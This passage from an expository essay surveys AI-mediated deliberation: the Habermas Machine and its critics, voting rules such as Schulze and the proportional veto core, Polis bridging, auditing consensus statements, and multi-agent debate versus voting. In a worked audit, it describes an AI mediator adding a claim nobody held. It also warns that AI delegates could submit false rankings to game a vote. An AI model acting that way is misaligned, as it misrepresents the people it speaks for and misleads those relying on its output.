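Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine treats agreement as something deliberation must produce. A discussion could reasonably end with people recognising that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine always delivers a statement. On his reading, Habermas thought that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and recently called consensus "unattainable". Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, and whether that agreement is morally inclusive.

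Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from their deepest beliefs. A statement could record where people agree and where they disagree, and so prepare the group for a vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise notes that users could instruct the machine to highlight disagreement.

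The AI mediator can write such a statement, but its selection method favours text that people are likely to endorse, which may be bland rather than an accurate account of their disagreement. The council could guard against this by publishing each resident's private rating beside the statement and including "we have not agreed" as an option in the final vote.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the system treats fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction. He cites the 2022 predecessor for this, and the criticism fits that system better than its replacement, which uses a ranked election.

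A small experiment suggests that an AI mediator's goal can affect participants' opinions. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, had 16 master's students discuss two Dutch climate policies in online groups of four. Every few minutes, an AI joined the chat. In some sessions it summarised the common ground and suggested a compromise. In others it used a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people to find a point of view that the group lacked, and argued from it. With the AI that sought common ground, more students moved further in the direction their group already leaned. With 16 students, the result is only suggestive, and the students could also influence one another directly, unlike users of the Habermas Machine.

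### Arguing only through the mediator

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote two short texts per question and otherwise only rated, ranked and chose statements. They never replied to one another. Palomo Hernández argues that this turns people into suppliers of opinions for the machine and leaves out the public giving of reasons that makes deliberation legitimate. He adds that the machine treats people's preferences as if they formed outside the process. The results count against that last point, because many people changed their positions after reading the statements.

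Privacy kept anyone from dominating the discussion or sighing when Ewa spoke. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a plan people support may still fail if those who have to carry it out don't trust one another.

A single channel also makes omissions more serious. At an ordinary meeting, everyone would hear Ben mention the gas company's roadworks. If he instead writes about them in his opinion and the machine leaves them out of its drafts, nobody else learns of them, and Ben may not realise they matter enough to raise again in his critique.

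The panel could combine the two methods by arguing in person first and then using the machine only to draft the result, with a human chair editing the text before the residents see it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that human facilitators could use the machine's drafts in this way.

### False claims and added ones

The machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also doesn't inform participants, and only looks for common ground among people who are supposed to be informed already. The virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. If three of the five residents wrongly believe the buses are electric, a draft can faithfully record their mistake, and all five may endorse the draft.

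In 2026 Tessler and colleagues suggested adding an AI adviser that could answer participants' questions from sources the organisers had vetted. They also warn that whoever chooses the facts can "cook the books" against a minority. A panel could reduce that risk by letting both sides approve the sources.

The machine also depends on people writing what they really think. Since revisions tend to move towards the objectors, Ewa might gain by sounding more hostile to the plan in her critique than she is. How much she would gain is hard to predict. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced one person's critique, their AI mediator's final statement barely changed.

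A participant who reads a polished draft may not notice which parts came from the group and which from the model. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes tracing every clause to the people behind it. The software would find the contributions most similar to the clause, remove them, and generate the text again. If the clause about permits disappears when Dev's opinion is removed, it probably came from Dev. If it remains no matter which resident's opinion is removed, either several residents made the point or the model supplied it. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the council would need to repeat each test several times.

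Zaghouani also proposes a penalty for leaving out important critiques. For each critique, the penalty is its importance multiplied by (1 − *s*), where *s* is its similarity to the closest clause in the draft. If Dev's critique has an importance of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, the draft loses 0.7 points. The system is only a plan and has not been tested. A draft could dismiss Dev's point and still avoid most of the penalty, because a clause like "Some residents wrongly fear losing access to the pharmacy" would score as very similar to his critique. Zaghouani would therefore also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and let people ratify or veto the final text.

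### Opinions that model-written summaries leave out

Writing a group statement requires summarising people's opinions before reconciling them, and models newer than Chinchilla still tend to represent unusual opinions less well than common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For its study of minority opinions, 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The models summarised each set of opinions, and a separate model, trained on ratings from thousands of people, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

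Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

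Less than a tenth of the opinions fell into both minorities. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, often with a lot of uncertainty. Most people with rare arguments didn't think they were in a minority. A council therefore can't find the opinions most at risk just by asking who feels outnumbered. Dev might think his reason for opposing closure is ordinary, although nobody else on the panel has thought of it.

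The gaps are small, and the scoring model's judgements correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). Any short summary of 1,000 opinions will fit the typical ones best. But the bias was in the same direction in nearly every comparison, and a small average gap can hide a few opinions that the summary leaves out entirely.

The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in that study, but *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models summarising European Parliament debates under-represented people who spoke in the middle. Summarising in stages helped these speakers, but not speakers of languages for which models have less training text. The summaries represented the latter group less faithfully even when the models worked from official translations.

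Tessler and colleagues have tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five, and they would also use stages to extend it to larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into a final statement. People could check the text at every level, which they can't easily do with one summary of 1,000 opinions. But a rare point could be dropped at any level. If it has an 80% chance of being kept at each of the three levels, it has only a 51% chance of reaching the final statement.

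An election also cannot add a point that none of the candidate statements contains. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) therefore applies a standard of fairness while the model is writing. It treats the statement as a series of choices, each adding a word or part of a word, and searches for the series that gives the least satisfied participant the best result.

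### Trials with the public

The Habermas Machine's participants had little at stake, because no government was going to act on their statements. In a trial called Waves, the think tank Demos and its partners are working with councils. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (Demos, 2026) describes the first of these projects, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed social care. From these, the organisers randomly selected 41 who reflected the borough's population to discuss the subject in three online sessions. The organisers then took the group's ideas back to the wider public before a final round of deliberation.

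Demos' account is mostly about how people talked and doesn't describe a model writing a joint statement. In part of the sessions, small groups ran their own discussions, with software prompting anyone who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas in these discussions, but some groups were silent at first, and one participant reported that two others barely spoke. Demos hasn't decided whether small groups need human facilitators. It found that seeing one another on video helped participants form relationships, which caucus mediation doesn't let them do.

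An AI mediator may also affect who takes part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey asked about the idea and didn't show people any statements, so some might change their minds after trying it. A council that announces an AI mediator should still check who declines the invitation, because the mediator's statement won't take account of their views.

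## Choosing a statement that minorities can accept

The Habermas Machine's drafts gave minorities roughly proportional weight on average, but Dev and Ewa can't rely on an average when their own panel picks a draft. Whether they have a guarantee depends on the rule that chooses among the candidate statements. Suppose there are five candidates:

- *a*: close the street all week
- *b*: close it, but let permit holders drive in
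- *c*: close it on Sundays only
- *d*: keep it open with a lower speed limit
- *e*: keep it open and change nothing

Amara, Ben and Chloe rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. Dev and Ewa rank them in the reverse order.

### The Schulze rule

The Habermas Machine uses Markus Schulze's voting rule, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. Here that is *a*, which beats each of them by three to two.

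If the majorities form a cycle, the rule also counts indirect wins. A path from one option to another is a chain of wins, and its strength is the smallest majority in the chain. One option defeats another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. Suppose that, among 100 residents, full closure beats Sunday closure with 65 votes, Sunday closure beats an open street with 70, and an open street beats full closure with 60. Full closure defeats the open street because its path through Sunday closure has strength 65, while the path back has strength 60. It also defeats Sunday closure, by 65 to 60, so it wins.

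Schulze's rule stops near-duplicates from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model often writes the same statement several times in different words. Suppose the model had written three versions of *a*, and Amara, Ben and Chloe each preferred a different one. Under plurality voting, in which people vote only for their favourite, each version would get one vote and *e* would win with two. Under Schulze's rule, every version still beats *e* by three to two. In general, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, and under Schulze's rule adding a clone never helps or hurts the options that aren't clones of it. Schulze discusses this property in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018).

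The protection covers only exact clones. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call it brittle for that reason, and cite an election in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) where near-clones change the result. This could easily happen to the panel. Suppose the only candidates are *a* and *e*, so *a* wins. The model then adds a version of *a* in which the cafés pay for a new car park. Four members rank it just above *a*, but Chloe ranks it below *e* because she would rather keep the street open than charge the cafés. The new version beats *a* by four to one, *a* beats *e* by three to two, and *e* beats the new version by three to two. As a result, the open street (*e*), which had lost, ties with the new version for first place.

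A bigger problem for Dev and Ewa is that the rule is majoritarian. Although they have two-fifths of the votes, *a* would win no matter how they ranked the original five candidates.

### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. If there are *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can veto *mk*/*n* options, rounded up, minus one. On the panel, two members can veto one statement and three members can veto two. Dev and Ewa can therefore veto *a*, and the other three can veto *d* and *e*. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no group can veto, which here are *b* and *c*.

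Any group whose members have similar preferences has this power, even if no one identified it as a group beforehand. One person alone can't veto any of the five statements, but if there were twenty, Dev could veto the three he liked least.

Egor Ianovski and Aleksei Kondratev explain in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) that the core always contains at least one option. They also cite Moulin's proof that it is the smallest set with this guarantee if the rule treats voters alike. Giving groups more blocking power than the core does could therefore leave the panel with nothing to choose. But the core can be large, with half the options in it on average when there are many voters, few options and random preferences.

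The panel then has to choose a statement from the core. Chooi and colleagues suggest using another score, such as the Borda count, which gives a statement one point for every statement ranked below it on each ballot. Here *a* gets 12 points, *b* 11 and *c* 10. Because *a* is outside the core, the panel would choose *b*, closure with permits. A council that wants a different balance between majority power and minority protection could use the rules in *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), which have a setting for adjusting it.

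A veto lets a minority avoid what it likes least, but doesn't guarantee that it will like the result. Dev and Ewa rank *b* fourth out of five, so the council still has to ask them privately whether they accept it.

### When the candidates are unlimited

A language model can always write another statement, so Chooi and colleagues replace a set's share of the options with the probability that the model's next statement will belong to that set. A group *T* blocks a statement if there is a set *S* of other statements that everyone in *T* prefers to it, and

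Pr(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

Here |*T*| is the number of people in the group and ε (epsilon) is a margin. Without a margin, the core can be empty, because for every statement the model may be able to write another that everybody likes slightly more. With a margin of ε, at least a fraction ε of what the model writes is always in the core.

A statement's critical epsilon is the smallest margin at which no group can block it. Lower values mean better common ground. If the model is equally likely to write each of the panel's five statements, the values are:

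| Statement | Group with the best case against it | Share of statements they all prefer | Share they must exceed | Critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Dev, Ewa | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| *b* | Dev, Ewa | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| *c* | Amara, Ben, Chloe | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| *d* | Amara, Ben, Chloe | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| *e* | Amara, Ben, Chloe | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |

To find a statement in the core without examining every possible text, Chooi and colleagues have the model write a long list of statements. They then pick a voter at random, ask which remaining statement that person likes least, and delete it. They repeat this until one statement is left.

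On the panel, this takes four deletions. If four different members make them, *b* wins if Dev or Ewa is left out, and *c* wins otherwise. Both are in the core. But the method can pick the same person more than once, and if Amara made all four deletions, *a* would win. The guarantee therefore depends on a long list and many random picks.

The required number of statements grows roughly with 1/ε². By the formula in the paper, a 95% chance of finding a statement with a critical epsilon of at most 0.2 requires about 2,400 statements, and lowering that limit to 0.1 raises the number to about 10,800. These numbers don't depend on population size.

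Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose voters divide equally between two statements, and the model writes one of them slightly more often. Which statement belongs in the core depends on which one the model writes more often. Finding that out is like detecting a slight bias in a coin. Writing a good statement is much easier than identifying it. If the model writes thirty statements, there is at least a 95% chance that one or more of them will have a critical epsilon of at most 0.1.

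Nobody can pick their least favourite out of 10,800 statements. People could compare two at a time, but the whole procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a council would have to either use far fewer statements and give up the formal guarantee, or let a model predict people's answers.

### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested how well small samples work, using simulated preferences. For each of six American political topics, the language model GPT-5 mini played 100 people with detailed fictional biographies. It wrote a statement for each of 100 such people, and then ranked all the statements from each voter's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical epsilon for all 100 voters and statements. They also had a GPT model write new statements of common ground.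 These are the averages for three of the topics:

| How the statement was chosen or written | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule that picks from the sample's core | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |
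| Written by GPT from the topic alone | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.0200 |
| Written by GPT from the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0095 |

The veto rule did best on every topic, and plurality did worse than choosing at random. The average for Schulze's rule was close to zero, so cases like the panel's, where the winner has a critical epsilon of 0.2, must have been rare. Chooi and colleagues say the model-written statements did better than Schulze's choices. Their averages support this for abortion and policing, but on the other four topics Schulze's rule did better than every version of the GPT method.

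The model-written statements did much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a statement written from the topic alone had an average critical epsilon of 0.28 for these voters, compared with 0.18 for a random choice and 0.001 for the veto rule. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its average to 0.11. A statement written for a presumed average public can therefore be a very poor fit for a particular group.

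One model wrote the statements and supplied all the voters' rankings, and real people may disagree more sharply or less predictably. Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the voting rules in a public collection of real preference data, but the people in that data weren't ranking statements of common ground.

### Publishing several statements

The council could instead publish a few statements that together represent everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard for such a slate, called balanced justified representation. If 100 residents get five statements, each statement must be assigned to 20 of them. The slate fails if at least 20 residents would all rate another possible statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

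Their method builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement whose lowest rating among its 20 strongest supporters is as high as possible. It assigns those 20 people to the statement, then repeats the search with the people who remain. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate meets the standard if a language model can write the best statement at each step and predict everyone's ratings perfectly.

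In an August 2024 trial, a hundred US residents wrote about abortion policy, and GPT-4o produced five statements from their answers. Another hundred people rated the statements, and the researchers then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one gave a rating below "well".

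Much of this success may come from having five statements to match people to. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for a representative slate, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method left less room for complaint. At most five people could jointly object to its slate by pointing to a statement on the simpler slate, while up to nine could object to the simpler slate by pointing to a statement on the elaborate one. It would have taken 20 people to show that either slate failed the standard.

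In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. A view that nine-tenths of people hold then gets about nine-tenths of the text. Their guarantee also allows for the model's errors. Suppose its predicted ratings are wrong by up to one point, and the statements it writes win at least 80% of the support that the best possible statement would. Then take any group 1.25 times the size normally needed for a claim. If another statement would have given every member at least a certain rating, at least one member's actual rating is no more than two points below that level.

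They tested this on texts from real people, including 41 who had suggested improvements to the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. With 164 words to represent them all, the method got an average rating of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for asking GPT-4o directly. However, GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, because the researchers couldn't ask the original writers.

A slate can represent Dev and Ewa without either having to endorse anyone else's view, but it doesn't determine what happens to the street. The council could publish a slate beside the recommendation so that readers can see which views the recommendation had to reconcile.

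### Polis and bridging

Some online platforms look for statements that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. The best known is Polis, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021). Participants post short comments and vote on one another's. The software estimates the missing votes, places people on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, and groups those with similar opinions into clusters. It then scores each comment by multiplying together its approval rates in all the clusters.

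Suppose Polis finds one cluster of 60 residents and another of 40. If 95% of the first cluster and 20% of the second approve a comment, it scores 0.19. If 65% of each cluster approve a comment, it scores 0.42, although overall support is 65% in both cases.

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority, and even one small group can keep a comment's score low by uniting against it. But the score protects only the clusters that the software finds. Suppose ten residents can't walk far, and six of them are in the larger cluster and four in the smaller. If everyone else supports closing the street without exemptions, that comment gets 90% approval in both clusters and scores 0.81. Under the proportional veto core, those ten residents could block the comment if there were enough candidates and all ten preferred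 more than 90% of them to it. The project warns that scores can vary considerably with the choice of clusters.

Multiplying approval rates also does not weight clusters in proportion to their size. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with clusters of 70 and 30 people and a comment that 60 people approve. If 60% of each cluster approve, the score is 0.36. If 30 people from each cluster approve, the score rises to 0.43, although less than half of the larger cluster now approves. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which favours comments with similar approval rates across groups. Its organisers usually choose the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

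Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead of one, with each comment dividing participants into those who approve it and those who don't. A comment's bridging score is its average performance across the divisions made by all the other comments. If someone posts "I can't walk from the car park", the ten residents then count as a group. But theirs is only one division among perhaps hundreds, so their objection may hardly affect the average. The method handles missing votes better than a single set of clusters does, but it doesn't give the residents a veto.

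### Who writes the candidates

A weakness of the proportional veto core is that the mix of candidates determines how much a group can block. Suppose the model writes *a* half the time and each of the panel's other four statements an eighth of the time. Dev and Ewa still prefer everything else to *a*, but they can no longer block it, because everything else is now only 50% of the output and they need more than 60%. Amara, Ben and Chloe need more than 40%, and they all prefer *a*, which is 50% of the output, so they can block all the others. The core shrinks to *a* alone, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

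Sampling fairly from the members may not solve this. If the model gives each resident an equal share of the candidates but writes only their first choices, it produces *a* 60% of the time and *e* 40% of the time, and again only *a* is in the core. Dev and Ewa's veto is useful only if the model also writes compromises. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates and only avoided exact repeats.

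Chooi and colleagues defend counting repeats. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries that everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slim majority prefers the insulting summary, Schulze's rule chooses it, because the 99 neutral ones count for no more than one. Under the core, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block it if all its members prefer the neutral summaries. The repeats are evidence that the insulting summary is unusual, but this argument works only if voters accept the model's output as a measure of what is usual.

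Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of candidates should be broadly acceptable to the voters. The council could let both sides approve the model's instructions before it writes any candidate statements. It could also recalculate the core with candidates from a different model, and treat a statement with caution if it is no longer in the core.

### Misreporting rankings

These rules also depend on people ranking statements honestly, and sometimes they can gain by lying. Suppose 100 residents rank three options as follows:

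| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Full closure | Closure with permits | Open street |
| 40 | Closure with permits | Full closure | Open street |
| 15 | Open street | Closure with permits | Full closure |

Closure with permits beats both other options, so it wins under Schulze's rule. If the 45 supporters of full closure pretend that permits are their last choice, permits still beat full closure with 55 votes, but full closure beats the open street with 85, and the open street beats permits with 60. Full closure then has a path of strength 60 to permits, through the open street, against 55 in the other direction, so it wins. If the 40 supporters of permits respond by pretending that full closure is their last choice, the open street wins, although it is the true last choice of 85 residents.

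People can also misuse vetoes. Suppose Dev and Amara must each delete one of three options, and Dev goes first. He prefers permits, then Sunday closure, then a toll. Amara prefers Sunday closure, then permits, then a toll. If Dev honestly deletes the toll, Amara deletes permits and Sunday closure wins. If he deletes Sunday closure instead, Amara deletes the toll to avoid her last choice, and Dev gets permits.

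In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings, and under which at least three options can win, either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. It remains unclear how serious this incentive to lie is for vetoes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies several ways of letting groups block a proposal, assumes that voters are truthful and leaves the study of their incentives to later work.

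Dev's trick depends on knowing Amara's ranking and the veto order. The council can make such lies riskier by collecting all the rankings privately and at the same time, then choosing the veto order at random. It should be especially careful with AI delegates, which could test thousands of false rankings against their predictions of everyone else's. Asking each owner to confirm the ranking before the delegate submits it would at least make the owner responsible for any lie.

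## Deciding how far to trust an agreement

Before relying on five residents' unanimous recommendation to close the high street, a councillor who wasn't at the meeting needs to know whether all five hold that position and whether its factual claims are likely to be true. These need separate checks, because the recommendation can accurately reflect a mistake all five share, or include a correct forecast they never made.

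### Auditing whether the statement represents the members

Suppose an AI mediator drafted this statement, and all five residents raised their hands for it: "We recommend closing the high street to cars, with access for disabled permit holders. The air will be cleaner, the side roads can take the extra traffic, and most traders support the plan." The audit results below are invented.

Before showing residents the statement, the auditor asks each of them alone what the council should do and why. Someone other than the chair should ask, using the same question the residents answered before the meeting. If a resident doesn't reply, the auditor records that and doesn't count it as consent. Amara, Ben, Chloe and Dev say they support closure with permits, but Ewa says she would keep the street open.

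The auditor then shows each resident the statement and asks whether the council may publish it as their position. Ben supports closure but says no, because he doubts that the side roads can cope. Ewa also says no. All five residents agreed in public, but in private four support the verdict and only three endorse the statement.

The next step is to trace every claim to someone who holds it. The auditor asks each resident what they think about the traders and how they know, because asking "Do you agree that most traders support the plan?" would invite a yes.

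| Claim in the statement | Residents who hold it |
|---|---|
| The council should close the street, with access for permit holders | Amara, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| The air will be cleaner | All five |
| The side roads can take the extra traffic | Chloe |
| Most traders support the plan | Nobody |

Amara, Chloe and Dev endorsed a text containing a claim that none of them holds, because each assumed that one of the others had asked the traders. The mediator had added the claim. The council should delete the claim unless someone finds evidence for it.

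The auditor also lists every objection in the residents' initial views, the transcript and their critiques of the draft. An auditor who read only the final speeches would miss objections that had dropped out of the discussion, as facts did in the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied. Dev objected to the walk to the pharmacy, and he says permits settle it. Ben asked how the side roads would cope while the gas company digs one of them up, and nobody replied. Ewa said her deliveries arrive at midday. Chloe suggested moving them to the early morning, but Ewa's supplier doesn't deliver then. The statement leaves out Ben's and Ewa's objections.

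An objection shouldn't lapse just because the meeting ended. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents play the groups that a policy affects and debate the policy. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. Under that rule, the panel would have to withdraw its claim about the side roads. Ewa's case is harder because Chloe did reply. If only the objector can decide whether a reply is good enough, one stubborn person can keep an objection open indefinitely, but if the group decides, a majority can dismiss any objection. The auditor can record Chloe's reply and note that Ewa rejects it.

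Finally, the auditor asks people who changed their position why they did, and compares their answers with what they wrote before the meeting, since people often don't notice that their views have changed. Dev wrote that he would reconsider if he could still get to the pharmacy. He now says he would not support closure without permits, so the permits do seem to explain his change. Ewa says she changed her position because four hands were already up and her last bus was about to leave. With AI delegates, the auditor can test an explanation by rerunning the discussion several times without the argument that supposedly changed a delegate's position.

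A private answer isn't always a better guide than a public one. In private, people no longer feel the pressure Elster described to appeal to the common good, and they may fall back on self-interest. Someone might also disown a decision because it has become unpopular. The auditor therefore asks for reasons as well as a yes or no. Ewa gives the same reason she gave at the meeting, so the council has no cause to think she came up with it later.

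After the audit, the council could publish this instead:

> Four of the five members recommend closing the high street to cars, with access for disabled permit holders. The fifth would keep it open because her shop's deliveries arrive at midday. All five expect cleaner air. The panel has not settled whether the side roads can take the extra traffic during the gas works.

In a larger group, the auditor could interview a random sample and let everyone challenge the text. Zaghouani suggests limiting each person to three challenges per round, to prevent flooding, but allowing up to nearly five for people whose opinions few others share. Neither an average minority weight nor a place in the proportional veto core can replace these questions.

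### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even if all five residents sincerely believe that the side roads can handle the traffic, they may be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when agreement is good evidence on a factual question like this. It doesn't apply to the question of whether clean air matters more than convenience, unless that question also has a correct answer.

Suppose an odd number *n* of judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

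*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. If *p* is above one-half, *P* rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one-half, *P* falls towards 0.

If each of five judges is right with probability *p* = 0.6, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 73.3% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

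If a judge is right 60% of the time, a group of identical copies of that judge is also right only 60% of the time, however many copies there are. The council can check for this problem by measuring how often a group is unanimous. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be unanimous on only about 9% of yes-or-no questions. Even if each were right 90% of the time, they would be unanimous on 59%. So if five AI agents often make mistakes but agree on nearly everything, their errors aren't independent.

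### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents built on the same model are nearly copies of each other. Assigning them different roles can vary their answers, but it doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks.

Agreement between different models is weaker evidence of a right answer than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree with each other even when both are wrong. This is more common when they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. When both models in one closely related pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so switching a council to better models may make their individual answers more reliable but their agreement less informative.

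*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together they provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority verdict was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent, and it did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

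A common formula for the number of effective votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, this gives 2.1 effective votes. With a thousand judges it gives 2.5, and no number of judges can take it higher. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise concludes that adding AI judges can't increase independent evidence without limit while their errors remain positively correlated.

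The council could estimate this correlation by asking the models questions with known answers, such as whether shop takings fell in other towns that closed their high streets, and counting how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Whether debate beats voting

For a factual question, the council could have several AI agents debate the answer, or ask each one separately and take a vote. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of debate, in which agents revise their answers in rounds, and found that it improved accuracy. In *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024), Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling several answers and choosing the most common, and that the results of debate depended heavily on its settings.

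A group that debates may do better than a single agent just because it has more members. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also taking a vote before any debate. This is the average accuracy over seven tests:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

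Debate did better than the vote on some tests. On medical questions, Qwen's best result with debate was 82%, compared with 79% for the vote. But on arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while groups that debated for three rounds, with every agent reading every answer, scored 67%.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that resembles drawing tokens from a bag. An agent's bag contains tokens for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a token at random and puts it back. After each round, it adds one matching token for every answer it has read, including its own.

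Suppose five agents each start with three tokens for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If all five answer correctly, each agent's chance rises to 80%. If all five answer wrongly, it falls to 30%. On average, three answers are right and two are wrong, which leaves the chance at 60%. Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

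A vote taken after the debate can be less accurate than one taken before. In this example, the first vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have added the same tokens, so they tend to be wrong together, and a second vote is right 66.7% of the time.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of the agents it reads, and that every answer counts equally, however good the reasons behind it. The second assumption leaves out what deliberation is supposed to contribute. If sound arguments persuade agents more often than unsound ones, the agents' average chance of being right should rise.

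The assumption seems roughly right for the small models that Choi and colleagues tested, because the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. The researchers also tried a version in which agents never gave up a correct answer. This raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%, but it requires knowing the answers in advance. In a practical substitute, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. That version reached at most 76%, slightly below the vote without debate.

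Other work looks for conditions under which debate should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which debate can outperform a majority vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents learn from one another. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate should improve accuracy if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident agents are right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models to criticise what they read, so that their revisions tend towards the truth.

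### How to end a debate

A debate also needs a rule for turning the agents' positions into one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules in groups of three agents. Four used a vote after a period of discussion, and the other three ended the discussion once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed.

Voting did better than requiring agreement on three reasoning tests, by an average of 13.2 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from a set of murder mysteries and a reading comprehension test. Requiring agreement did better on three knowledge tests, by an average of 2.8 points. It also did better on reading questions that the text didn't answer, especially when all the agents had to agree. The decision rule may not explain the whole difference, because groups that voted talked for 3.4 rounds on average, compared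 with 1.4 for groups that had to agree.

An agent's approval of an answer may mean little. Under a voting rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

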